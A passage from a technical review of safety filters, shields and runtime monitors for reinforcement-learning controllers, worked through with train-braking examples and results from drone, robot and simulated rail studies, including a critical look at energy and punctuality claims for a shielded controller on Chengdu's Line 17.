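1. It chooses measurements, weights and an acceptable probability of error, without looking at the measured values.
2. It subtracts that probability from a safety budget fixed in advance. If too little budget remains, it skips the calculation.
3. It calculates the new bound and keeps it if it is tighter than the old one.
4. It checks the proposed command against the envelope and applies the fallback if the command fails.

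The shield must not have access to the values in step 1, because it could then select the most favourable measurements and discard the rest. For a similar reason, it must not reuse a measurement in a later cycle. A neural network can make the choices in step 1, since a poor choice wastes budget but does not invalidate the bound.

If the model's assumptions hold and the train starts in the safe set, the theorem guarantees that the train stays safe for the whole run with probability at least one minus the budget. Most of the experiments used a budget of one in ten million per episode. Over a million journeys, that budget would allow up to a 10% chance of at least one failure.

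Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to control simulated trains with no shield, with a fixed worst-case shield and with the adaptive shield. One train repeatedly carried goods over the same hill, and the others ran on a variety of tracks. The return is the total reward per episode. All figures are averages over three training runs.

| Track | Crashes in training, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, fixed shield | Return, adaptive shield |
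|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hill | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Varied, irregular slopes, precise sensors | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Varied, smoother slopes, noisy sensors | 94 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |

No trains crashed with either shield. The adaptive shield recovered between about half and nine-tenths of the return lost with the fixed shield. The simulated tracks were designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the absence of crashes shows that the software works, but not whether real tracks satisfy those assumptions.

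Writing such a shield takes expertise, although 27 of the 32 proof tasks in the study needed little or no human guidance. Shielding increased the computing time for training by at most 15%.

### Statistical models of hidden conditions

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, predict the machine's next state without equations of motion. They use a weighted sum of the outputs of neural networks trained in advance. During operation, the program fits the weights to recent motion, so the prediction adapts to hidden conditions such as friction or mass without retraining the networks.

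The shield sets its margin by conformal prediction, which bounds the next prediction error using the sizes of past ones. For a 2% failure rate and 99 past errors, the margin is the 98th smallest error. If the errors are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely, the next error has at least a 98% chance of staying within this margin. Kwon and colleagues use a version that adjusts the margin as errors change. The shield predicts the result of several candidate actions, subtracts the margin from each predicted distance to danger, and picks one of the safest. If none passes, it picks the least unsafe one.

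Their theorem limits the long-run share of time steps with a violation to

δ + ε(1 − δ),

where δ is the failure rate of the predictions and ε accounts for steps on which the shield finds no safe action. Even if ε is zero, a δ of 2% would allow a train with half-second control cycles 144 unsafe steps per hour. The theorem does not limit ε, and it guarantees nothing about any particular step.

In the experiments, two simulated robots performed four tasks each. Training varied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction between 0.3 and 1.7, and the tests used values outside this range, from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. The shield, together with a training method that discourages risky actions, gave a better balance of reward and violations than six other algorithms, even though Kwon and colleagues gave those algorithms the true hidden values. Episodes took between 5% and 45% longer to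 compute. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if users trust the probabilities when the method's assumptions do not hold, and they recommend using the shield as only one layer of protection.

Another common choice is a Gaussian process, which estimates an unknown function from data and puts an uncertainty band around the estimate, narrow near measurements and wider elsewhere. The designer chooses a formula, called the kernel, that determines how closely nearby values should resemble each other. A filter can treat the edge of the band as the worst case, but its guarantee then depends on how well the kernel fits the real function. Feng and colleagues argue that experiments can rarely validate such assumptions, whereas a limit on how fast a slope changes at least describes the track.

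*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a linear model in transformed variables and tightens the barrier condition by a margin estimated from data not used in training. It had no violations when balancing a simulated pole on a cart, but on more complex walking and running tasks it reduced violations only in some settings. The margin covers errors like those in the data, but a new surface can produce larger ones.

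### Filters that are themselves neural networks

A program can also learn the safe set directly. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to predict the future safety reward of each action. Safe states earn a positive reward, and entering the unsafe region incurs a large penalty. Reinforcement learning normally discounts later rewards, so a distant crash would count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty 100 steps away would lose 63% of its weight. The method therefore increases the penalty with time to cancel the discount.

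With exact predictions, the best achievable value is positive in the safe set and negative in every state from which a violation is unavoidable. A filter that overrides any action valued at zero or below then provably keeps the system in the safe set. The proof does not cover a network that only approximates these values, so in practice the designer raises the threshold until the filter appears safe. For a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, a search set this threshold at 67.38, and the filter had no violations in 100 test episodes. A filter that fails in 3% of episodes would still have about a 5% chance of passing such a test.

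Verifying a learned barrier function in advance gives stronger evidence but becomes slow for larger networks. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, ran an existing verifier on barrier functions for one satellite approaching another. The verifier took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of eight neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. It had not finished after two hours for a network with eight layers of 16 neurons.

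Their alternative checks only the region that the satellite could soon reach. At each step, a monitor calculates this region from a model and the limits on the commands. If the region touches unsafe states, the monitor examines the nearby edge of the learned safe set. The network is linear within each of many small pieces, so checking the barrier condition in one piece requires only solving linear inequalities. If the condition fails anywhere, the monitor triggers a fail-safe response.

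If the monitor approves, the barrier condition is guaranteed to hold along the satellite's path for a chosen time ahead. This guarantee requires an accurate prediction region and a check that always finishes before the next one starts. The average check took less than 16 milliseconds of the 100-millisecond control interval, but an average does not show that every check was fast enough. For a defective network with 16 layers, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A train monitor would have to look ahead at least as long as the train takes to stop, which from 20 m/s is 20 seconds when braking at 1.0 m/s² and 40 seconds at 0.5 m/s².

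Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, need no model of the machine. They monitor a learned risk value R, which is never negative and is at least 1 outside the safe set. If R never rises on average, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most its starting value. The monitor tests this condition with a score that starts at 1 and is multiplied at each step by

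1 + λ × (change in R).

The stake λ depends only on earlier changes. The monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches 1/α, because the probability of this ever happening is at most α when R does not rise on average.

This limits false alarms but not missed ones. The score must not become negative, so λ can be at most 1/R. If R rises steadily from 0.2 to 1, a value that guarantees no safety, the score can reach only 5. With α at 10%, that is too low to trigger the alarm, which requires a score of 10.

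Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on a learned robot-arm controller with faults such as rotated commands or a steady push on the hand. They lowered the alarm threshold early in each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to 27%. Without the monitor, the arm left its safe workspace in 83 of 180 runs. When alarms locked the arm's brakes, this fell to 19 runs with the lowered threshold and 40 with the standard one. In some of the remaining failures, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated to trigger an alarm. If each step lasted half a second, a train at 20 m/s would travel at least 350 metres in that time.

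### A patch of leaves

Leaves are a difficult case for all these methods because adhesion can change within metres or minutes. *A field methodology to assess the performance of rail cleaning* (White et al., 2025) describes how leaf material bonds to the rail as a black layer that becomes extremely slippery when wet. In a collision at Salisbury in England, drizzle had made such a layer worse just before the train passed. Grip can also fall without rain. In laboratory tests reviewed in *Field based investigation of low adhesion leaf layers* (Jaffe et al., 2024), it dropped markedly above 70% humidity at 1 and 10 °C, where condensation formed.

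Suppose a filter has learned on good rails that its train brakes at 1 m/s². With the train travelling at 20 m/s, the filter starts braking at the last moment, 200 metres before the end of the authority, but wet leaves on the next 100 metres allow only 0.3 m/s². The train leaves the patch at 18.4 m/s with 100 metres left and needs 170 metres to stop, so it overruns by 70 metres. Detecting the leaves at once would not help, because the train is already braking as hard as the rail allows.

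A fixed filter based on a deceleration of 0.5 m/s² would start braking 400 metres from the end. The train would then stop in time even if such leaves covered up to 285 metres of that distance, as long as it braked at 1 m/s² on the rest.

The methods fail for different reasons, depending on what they assume about change.

| Method | Assumption about change | Effect of a sudden leaf patch |
|---|---|---|
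| Fixed worst case | None, within the stated range | Guarantee holds if the range includes the leaves |
| Feng and colleagues, constant unknowns | Unknowns stay the same throughout the run | Tightened bounds become false and never loosen |
| Feng and colleagues, unknown varying with position | Change per metre never exceeds k | Guarantee holds only if k is large enough |
| Kwon and colleagues | Hidden conditions stay the same within an episode in the experiments | Margin may grow only after predictions have failed |
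| Gaussian process | Changes are as smooth as the kernel implies | Uncertainty band may be too narrow |
| Henzinger and colleagues | The model's prediction region always contains the real motion | Prediction may be wrong if the model omits the leaves |
| Cao and colleagues | None for the limit on false alarms | Alarm may come too late |

A large k keeps the shield safe but makes it no less cautious than a fixed filter. If the available braking falls from 1.0 to 0.3 m/s² over 10 metres, k must be at least 0.07 m/s² per metre. A measurement would then need a margin of 14 m/s² for a point 200 metres ahead, so the shield would have to use its worst-case value. A smaller k could let the train run faster, but the theorem would not cover the drop in braking caused by the leaves.

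Better information would have to arrive before the train reaches its last safe braking point. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, a robot learned to use a lamp to search for a bridge before crossing a river. A train could similarly test its brakes early, but this would measure adhesion only on the rail beneath it. A train ahead could report the adhesion it found, but drizzle might make the report out of date within minutes.

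Learning is more useful for quantities that change slowly or that engineers can map. For example, suppose a filter assumes that poor adhesion could limit braking to 0.5 m/s² and that a downhill slope could reduce it by another 0.1 m/s². It has to reserve 500 metres for a stop from 20 m/s. If it can establish that the track ahead is level, it needs only 400 metres under the same assumption about adhesion. Someone still has to choose the lowest adhesion to allow for. If the whole stretch allowed only 0.3 m/s², the train would need 667 metres, and the 400 reserved would be too few.

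## Experiments on how a filter affects learning

A filter can keep a machine safe but leave it unable to do its job, especially if the controller was trained without the filter. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) give a small example in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a program to cross a grid, then placed obstacles on the route it had learned. Without a shield, the program ran into an obstacle. With a simple shield that replaced each unsafe move with a stop, it stopped in front of the obstacle and stayed there. After retraining with the obstacles in place, it found the shortest way round.

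The obvious remedy is to train the controller with the filter running. This also prevents accidents during training, but it changes what the controller can learn from its mistakes.

### Filter in the environment or in the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of including a projection filter in training. Both use a common type of reinforcement learning with two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor proposes a command in each state, and the critic estimates the return that will follow. Training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate.

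If the filter is treated as part of the environment, the critic rates the command that the actor requested. The training algorithm needs no changes, because the filter is one more unknown mechanism between the request and its result, like the brakes. If the filter is treated as part of the policy (the rule that turns states into commands), the critic rates the corrected command, and training must also calculate how that command changes when the request changes.

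Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements, because the same actor with the same filter drives the machine in the same way. The arrangements can differ only in how well training finds the best actor. Even that difference disappears for algorithms in which the actor chooses its commands partly at random and the critic rates states rather than commands, because both arrangements then make identical adjustments at every step.

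### Many requests, one result

As a side effect, projection maps many unsafe requests to the same safe command, so the learner cannot tell them apart by their results. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. When the example train is moving at 20 m/s with 205 metres left, the filter clips every command to at most −0.5 m/s², so requests for −0.4, 0 and 0.3 m/s² all become −0.5 m/s². The train moves identically and the learner receives the same reward each time.

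Suppose that applying a command u gives a return of −(u + 0.6)², so the best command is to brake at 0.6 m/s², and that the actor currently requests r = 0.3. If the filter is in the environment, the return depends on the request as follows:

- −(r + 0.6)² if r is at most −0.5
- −0.01 if r is above −0.5.

An accurate critic is therefore flat at r = 0.3. Its slope is zero, so training leaves the actor where it is.

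If the filter is in the policy, the critic rates the applied command, −0.5. The critic's slope there is −2(−0.5 + 0.6) = −0.2, which correctly indicates that harder braking would be better. But training multiplies this slope by the rate at which the applied command changes with the request. That rate is zero when the request exceeds the limit, so the product is zero. Either way, the train keeps braking at 0.5 and the actor never learns that 0.6 is better.

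With several commands, the learner loses only part of the information. In the earlier example of a train with two brakes that must supply 0.8 m/s² between them, the filter changes requests of (0.2, 0), (0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.3). The learner can still find out how best to divide the braking between the brakes, but not that it should request more in total. At a corner where two constraints meet, it can lose both kinds of information.

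Aliasing does more harm when the filter is in the policy, because the projection itself produces the zero gradient and training cannot remove it. When the filter is outside the policy, the critic only approximates its effect, and the critic's errors may leave enough gradient to update the actor. A more accurate critic can therefore make learning harder.

### Penalties for correction

When the filter is part of the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, such as w(r − u)², where w is a weight that the designer chooses. With w = 1, the return in the example becomes −0.01 − (r + 0.5)² for requests above the limit. At r = 0.3 the slope is now −1.6, which pushes the actor towards harder braking. The critic also learns to expect later penalties, so the actor can learn that braking harder now avoids corrections later.

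When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward does not fix the projection's zero gradient. Researchers instead add the squared correction directly to the actor's loss. This term pulls the request down to −0.5, the edge of the permitted set, but no further, because the correction is zero beyond that point. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic to predict the total of present and future penalties for each request. This critic can move the actor's requests into the interior of the set.

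They tested these methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a drone in a vertical plane, steering past three obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives average returns over seven training runs for an algorithm with a deterministic actor. Values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, the table shows the result for the best of four weights.

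| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, extra loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Steering | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Putting the filter in the policy without a remedy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, partly because some training runs never converged. Both remedies for that arrangement helped on every task. The penalty critic did better where safe commands were usually good too, and the extra loss did better in the steering task, where the best safe commands lie at the edge of the permitted set. The penalty in the environment had mixed results.

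Small differences in the table mean little because results varied widely (the standard deviations for steering are around 20) and choosing the best of four weights makes the remedies look better than they are. Statistical tests confirmed that, on each task, at least one of the two remedies in the policy matched or beat the penalty in the environment. However, training with the filter in the policy took roughly 4 to 12 times as long.

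Aliasing can also severely impair an actor that chooses its actions partly at random. On the pendulum, such an actor had an average return of −177 without a remedy and about −7 with the extra loss.

### What a permissive filter costs in the long run

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a perfect filter does not itself lower the best return a controller could reach, a question the work above leaves open. They call a filter perfect if it passes every command that is certain to keep the machine inside the largest possible safe set, and replaces every other command with one that is certain to do so.

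According to their theorem, a machine with a perfect filter stays safe throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type still converges with the filter in place. If it finds the best controller for the filtered machine, that controller and the filter together perform as well as the best controller that is always safe.

The proof compares two equations. Let φ(s, a) be the command that the filter applies when the controller requests a in state s. The best controller for the filtered machine chooses a to maximise

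r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)].

Here r is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards, and E[V(s′)] is the expected best return from the next state. The command φ(s, a) is always safe, and the controller can get any safe command by requesting it. Maximising over requests is therefore the same as maximising over safe commands, so this equation is the same as the one for the best safe controller. The equation has only one solution, so the two best returns are equal.

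The theorem requires every training episode to start in the safe set and rewards to stay within fixed bounds. The machine, the rewards and the filter must not change over time. A filter that tightens its estimates during a journey does change, unless its current estimates count as part of the state.

The theorem also applies only to the long run, because it assumes an algorithm that converges on the best controller. A real algorithm may get stuck or take too long, and action aliasing is one reason why. The proof is for a perfect filter, although Oh and colleagues describe the result as covering a "sufficiently permissive" one. It does not quantify the loss from a filter that is nearly perfect.

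A cautious filter can lower performance without contradicting the theorem, because it blocks some commands that are safe. The earlier train takes 40 seconds instead of 30 to cover its last 400 metres when its filter assumes braking at 0.5 m/s² instead of 1.0. Training cannot recover the lost 10 seconds, because the filter blocks the commands needed to do so. If leaves might limit braking to 0.5 m/s² anywhere on that stretch, the same filter is not overcautious, because a train that must be safe in every case cannot take less than 40 seconds.

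This also explains why the fixed worst-case shield lowered returns in Feng and colleagues' train simulations. That shield was far from perfect, and the simulations compared the shielded controller with an unshielded one that could take risks. The theorem instead compares a filtered controller with the best safe one.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In one task, a small car had to reach a goal among four pillars. In another, it had to drive as fast as possible around a circle inside a square of walls. One filter used a neural network to estimate whether each state was safe. The other simulated the requested command followed by a learned fallback, and passed the command only if the car could then come to rest safely. The researchers trained each controller five times.

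The simulating filter had no violations on either task. The network filter had some, but fewer than two methods without a filter. One of those methods ended each episode at the first violation, and the other limited violations only on average. Final returns with either filter matched or exceeded those without one. On the circle task, the simulating filter led to faster learning and a clearly higher return than any other method. The theorem does not predict such a gain. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the car from wasting training time on runs into the wall. Because neither filter was perfect, these results show that the approach can work with approximate filters but do not test the theorem.

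### Filtering during training for a drone

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) made three changes to the training of a drone controller. They filtered its commands with a predictive safety filter, penalised the squared size of each correction, and started episodes only from states where the filter could find a safe plan. The simulated drone had to follow a figure of eight in 5 seconds. The researchers set the position limits 5% tighter than the figure, so a drone that followed it exactly would break them.

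The table compares controllers trained with all three changes with controllers trained without any. The highest possible return is 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 83% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210 | 222 | 67% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.2% |
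| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.2% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.2% |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.2% |

The filter's clearest benefit was safety during training, and the few remaining violations occurred because it used slack variables. After training, no controller broke a limit with the filter running. Final return was modestly higher, by 7% over training with neither filter nor penalty and by 2% over the best penalty for violations, with standard deviations of about 14 points.

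Each training step took about five times as long with the filter, but the drone needed only 40% as many steps to pass a return of 200. In simulation, the filter roughly doubled the computing time to reach that return. Needing fewer steps would matter more on a real machine, where each step takes time and causes wear.

The researchers then flew each controller five times on a real Crazyflie 2.0, a small four-rotor drone, always with the filter running. Out of a possible 375, the average return was 264 for controllers trained with neither filter nor penalty, 312 for those trained with a penalty for violations, and 316 for those trained with the filter and a correction weight of 1. Training with the penalty and no filter therefore achieved most of the improvement.

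The training took place in simulation, so the flights do not show how safe it would be to train on a real drone. The filter's guarantee was also weaker in flight, because the researchers set the allowance for error in its model at 0.052, although the largest error was 0.127. They chose the lower value because there were many outliers.

### Training with a filter and running without it

In the drone experiments with a correction weight of 1, removing the filter cut the return from 214 to 31. The controller had learned to rely on the filter, since it had little reason to avoid unsafe requests that the filter would correct anyway.

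In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) aimed to train a controller that would not need the filter. During training, they projected each command with a control barrier function and penalized the controller for violating the barrier condition or requesting a command far from the filtered one. They tested the method on a simulated point that had to reach a goal among obstacles in 1,000 random layouts.

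| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When tested without the filter, the controller trained with only the filter did worse than one that had never had a filter. The penalty accounts for nearly all the success without a filter, since adding the filter to the penalty during training raised the success rate by less than one percentage point, a difference that could be due to chance over 1,000 layouts. The filter helped more when random disturbances affected the motion, where the success rate was 91.7% with both and 87.6% with the penalty alone.

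Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to avoid obstacles and climb stairs. Without a filter, the real robot walked around obstacles even when commanded to walk into them. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, which a controller trained without the barrier function failed to climb. Yang and colleagues describe successful runs but give no failure rate.

Such a controller has learned to behave safely but lacks the filter's guarantee. A filter checks the command in whatever state the machine has reached, and its proof covers every state in the safe set. Training only adjusts a network to do well on average in the states it covers, and nothing checks the network's output in a new state. Yang and colleagues prove a bound on how far their barrier function can fall when the simulation moves in small time steps, but the bound applies to filtered commands.

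Testing cannot close this gap, because a controller that fails in 0.3% of layouts has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 1,000. Average returns are even less informative. The drone controller with a correction weight of 10 averaged 211 both with and without its filter, but removing the filter raised the standard deviation from 14 to 50. Every controller in that study broke limits without the filter, whatever its penalty.

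Yang and colleagues leave the filter out because a walking robot has noisy sensors and little computing power to spare. A filter loses its guarantee when it receives the wrong position, but removing it does not give the learned controller a guarantee. Where the filter can run reliably, the drone and point experiments both support keeping it. An engineer who wants a guarantee without a filter would have to verify the network itself, which is slow even for small networks.

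### What an intervention count measures

Markgraf and colleagues' results show why the filter's intervention rate can be a misleading measure of a learned controller. In the table, the filter is part of the environment unless stated otherwise, and the steering results are for an actor that chooses actions partly at random.

| Task and training | Average interventions | Average return |
|---|---|---|
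| Pendulum, no penalty | 0.01 | −11.5 |
| Pendulum, penalty weight 2 | 0 | −45.5 |
| Pendulum, filter in policy, penalty critic with weight 2 | 16.5 | −7.5 |
| Drone, no penalty | 194 | −49.4 |
| Drone, penalty weight 2 | 46 | −42.8 |
| Steering, no penalty | 57 | −19.5 |
| Steering, penalty weight 2 | 100 | −56.1 |

Of the three controllers on the pendulum, the one with the most interventions had the best return and the one with none had the worst. On the drone, fewer interventions were associated with a better return. In the steering task, penalizing corrections heavily led to more corrections and worse performance.

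An intervention may also make no difference to the journey. At 205 metres, the filter changes a request for 0.3 m/s² to −0.5, so the train moves exactly as it would if the controller had requested −0.5, but only the request for 0.3 counts as an intervention. With a perfect filter, a controller could request too much acceleration in every cycle and still drive as well as any safe controller can. A controller that keeps the train at the platform causes no interventions.

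The number of interventions also depends on the filter. With the barrier filter described earlier, a train coasting at 20 m/s with 300 metres left triggers an intervention if the decay rate α is 0.1 per second but not if it is 0.5. Counts are therefore comparable only between controllers that run under the same filter with the same settings, and interpreting them also requires the size of the corrections and the resulting performance. Counts are more informative for a switching filter such as ETCS, where each intervention applies the service brake or the emergency brake and can delay the train.

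## Simulated trains with filtered controllers

Several research groups have tested filtered controllers on simulated trains. In some studies, the controller drives a single train between stations and the filter constrains its speed. In others, trains run close together under virtual coupling and the filter constrains the gap between them. Few of these studies test the same controller with and without its filter, as the drone and robot experiments did, so it is often hard to tell which part of a design produced the result.

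### A shield and a search on Chengdu's Line 17

An early example is Shield SARSA. SARSA is a basic form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action from the sequences of actions it tries. According to *How to ensure a safe control strategy?* (Zhao, 2023), Shield SARSA planned an energy-efficient speed profile for a high-speed train without exceeding the speed limit. It planned for one train at a time, according to the title of the Shield SARSA paper listed in the bibliography of *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

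Most learned train controllers of that period had no such filter. Of the 11 studies Zhao lists, four penalised speeding in the reward, and two put the limit in the train model without explaining how the learning program respected it. Two others made the train brake only after it exceeded the limit. *A train trajectory optimization method based on the safety reinforcement learning* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a program that chooses again when the controller picks an unsafe action.

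Zhao's own controller reads the train's position, speed and elapsed time, and outputs a traction or brake command between −1 and 1. The reward penalises energy use, deviation from the timetable and abrupt changes in acceleration. A shield like the one Alshiekh and colleagues introduced checks each command after the controller chooses it.

If the shield rejects a command, the filter searches for a replacement. It simulates each safe command, lets the learned controller propose several next commands, and discards any that the shield rejects. It repeats these steps to look up to five steps ahead. Each state's score is its own reward plus 0.9 times the average score of the states that follow it. For example, a state with a reward of −3, followed by states that score −2 and −4, scores −5.7. The filter applies the safe command with the highest score. Projection would instead apply the nearest safe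 command, even if that made the train late or wasted energy.

Zhao trains an additional network to imitate the best complete journeys so far. These journeys contain the corrected commands, so the network can learn to request what the filter would have applied.

Zhao writes out the shield's rules only for a simplified example with three commands: accelerate, coast and brake. Where the limit is 120 km/h, the speed must stay above 1 and below 119 km/h, and the train must coast between accelerating and braking. The formula for the coasting rule is stricter than this and, taken literally, makes the train stop accelerating after a single step. The minimum speed would also prevent the train from stopping at a platform. The shield in the simulations may have had neither problem. None of the example rules covers the end of a movement authority, so "safe" here means only that the train keeps to the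 speed limits.

The simulations covered eight sections of Line 17 in both directions, giving 16 routes. The train weighed 337.8 tonnes and could accelerate or brake at up to 1.2 m/s². Zhao combined the framework with two standard learning algorithms, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and soft actor-critic (SAC), and compared the results with each algorithm alone and with each algorithm plus a shield but no search or additional network.

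With the full framework, the train never exceeded the speed limit on any route. On most routes, the full framework also earned a higher reward than the shield alone, which earned more than the unfiltered algorithm. The journal version, *Autonomous Operations With a Safe Reinforcement Learning Approach for Urban Rail Transit* (Zhao, Xun and colleagues, 2025), presents the same framework and again evaluates it on 16 sections.

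### Saving energy by running late

Zhao's preprint concludes that the framework completes the operating plan and reduces traction energy, but the running times cast doubt on both claims. The table gives the SAC version's averages for four of the 16 routes.

| Route | Planned time (s) | Simulated time (s) | Energy in the plan (kWh) | Simulated energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1, up | 86 | 136 | 52 | 29 |
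| Section 2, up | 183 | 215 | 116 | 54 |
| Section 7, down | 138 | 139 | 48 | 14 |
| Section 8, up | 172 | 171 | 63 | 75 |

Across both algorithms and all 16 routes, 30 of the 32 average times were longer than planned. Five of them exceeded the plan by more than the 30-second margin Zhao allowed. On the first route in the table, the standard deviation was 58 seconds, so some runs must have been far slower than the average.

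Slower running saves energy by itself. A train that takes 136 seconds instead of 86 runs at 63% of the average speed. If its speed were lower by the same proportion throughout the journey, its kinetic energy would be 60% lower. The reported energy fell by only about 43%, so the slower running could account for the whole saving.

The simulated energy column also accounts for energy that the train recovers while braking, whereas the column from the plan does not, because Zhao had no data on recovered energy from the real line. At 20 m/s, a train of this weight has about 19 kWh of kinetic energy, so recovering even half of it would matter on a route that takes 48 kWh.

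The routes on which the train ran nearly on time do not show whether the learned controller saves energy. The train used far less energy than planned on section 7 but 19% more on section 8, even with credit for recovered energy. A fair test would compare the learned controller with the best conventional driving strategy, using the same arrival time and counting recovered energy for both.

### Fewer interventions on unfamiliar track

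Zhao counted an intervention whenever the program had to choose a command again. After training with SAC, the shield alone intervened an average of 18 to 104 times per run, depending on the route. With the full framework, the average was below 0.4 on every route.

The results with DDPG varied more. Interventions fell from 35 to 0.2 per run on one route, but only from 18.8 to 18.6 on another. Several of Zhao's printed percentage reductions do not match the intervention counts. The reductions recalculated from the counts exceeded 90% in 22 of the 32 combinations of route and algorithm.

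The additional network had therefore usually learned to request commands that the shield accepts, but Zhao's transfer test shows that a controller can do this and still run far behind schedule. Zhao took controllers trained on section 8 and ran them on the other seven sections. The SAC controller needed no interventions on any of them, yet it took 391 seconds on a section planned for 204 and 293 seconds on one planned for 138. The DDPG controller took 1,147 seconds on a section planned for 276. Zhao counts only eight of the 14 transfers as successful.

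As a baseline in the same test, Zhao replaced the controller with one that always requested full acceleration and let the filter correct it. Such a train can still reach the next station because the filter controls it. This baseline needed between 34 and 163 interventions per run. On section 6, it needed 38 interventions and the transferred DDPG controller needed 21, so the learned controller needed less correction there but still relied heavily on the filter.

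Another test changed commands at random, with a probability of up to 50% and by up to 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. The resulting speed curves had a correlation of more than 0.985 with the originals. Adding 10 km/h to every speed would leave the correlation at 1, so this figure doesn't show that the train stayed below the limit. The test also didn't vary the train's mass, brakes or grip on the rail.

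Most calculations took less than 0.02 seconds, well within the 0.2-second control cycle that Zhao calls typical, but a filter has to finish in time in every cycle.

### A controller that remembers its commands

Sophia University's *Researchers develop a new reinforcement learning framework* describes a more recent design by Mingyu Lyu and Masafumi Miyatake, published in *IEEE Access* in March 2026. Their controller is a recurrent version of SAC, meaning that its neural network retains information from earlier steps. This can help because trains respond to commands late. If the brakes take one second to act, a train at 20 m/s travels 20 metres before it starts to slow down. During that second, its position and speed don't show that braking has been commanded, but a network that retains the command can account for it.

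The controller first learned from examples of expert driving and then by trial and error. A filter overrode commands that would make the train exceed a speed limit or leave it unable to brake in time. The filter therefore used a broader definition of safety than the one in Zhao's example.

Lyu and Miyatake simulated journeys of about two kilometres between stations, with slopes, changing speed limits and required arrival times. They compared their controller with DDPG, ordinary SAC and two other common learning algorithms. According to the university, it learned faster and performed better than all four. Its energy use was comparable to the theoretical minimum calculated by dynamic programming, a method that needs ideal conditions.

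The university gives no figures for energy, punctuality or interventions. The comparison also cannot isolate the filter's effect, because the new controller differed from ordinary SAC in its memory and expert examples as well as its filter. Running the finished controller without the filter would show how many unsafe commands the filter had been correcting.

### Deriving a safe gap for virtual coupling

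Filtering a following train's controller is harder because the point where the train must stop keeps moving. *Virtual Coupling Train Following Control Using High Order Control Barrier Functions* (Li, Tong and Giua, 2025) builds a filter from the relative braking distance.

Let d be the gap between the follower's front and the rear of the train ahead. The follower travels at v and the train ahead at w. If both brake, the follower needs v²/2S metres to stop and the train ahead needs w²/2E. Here S is the follower's service braking rate, which it uses in normal operation, and E is the emergency braking rate of the train ahead. With a margin m left between the stationary trains, the gap must satisfy

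d ≥ m + v²/2S − w²/2E.

This condition is not enough when the train ahead is much faster. With S = 1.5 and E = 1.8 m/s², a follower at 10 m/s needs 33 metres to stop and a train ahead at 20 m/s needs 111, so the formula would allow a negative gap. Li and colleagues therefore also require d ≥ m.

Together, the two conditions cover the whole stop. Because E is larger than S, the gap between two trains braking at these rates is smallest either at the beginning or once both have stopped. If the follower had the stronger brakes, the gap could be smallest in between.

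At 50 m/s (180 km/h), the stopping distances are 833 and 694 metres. The difference is about 139 metres (Li and colleagues give 138), to which the simulation adds a margin of 10 metres. Moving-block signalling would require the full 833 metres plus a margin. At 20 m/s, the difference is only 22 metres.

For the filter, the spare distance in each condition becomes a barrier function:

h₁ = d − m − v²/2S + w²/2E

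h₂ = d − m.

Li and colleagues let h₁ fall no faster than its own square, so dh₁/dt ≥ −h₁². If the follower accelerates at a and the train ahead at c, the rate of change is

dh₁/dt = w − v − va/S + wc/E.

Solving for a gives the limit on a moving follower's acceleration:

a ≤ S[(w(1 + c/E) + h₁²)/v − 1].

The table shows this limit in m/s² when both trains are travelling at 20 m/s.

| Spare distance h₁ (m) | Train ahead holds its speed | Train ahead brakes at 1.8 m/s² |
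|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.50 |
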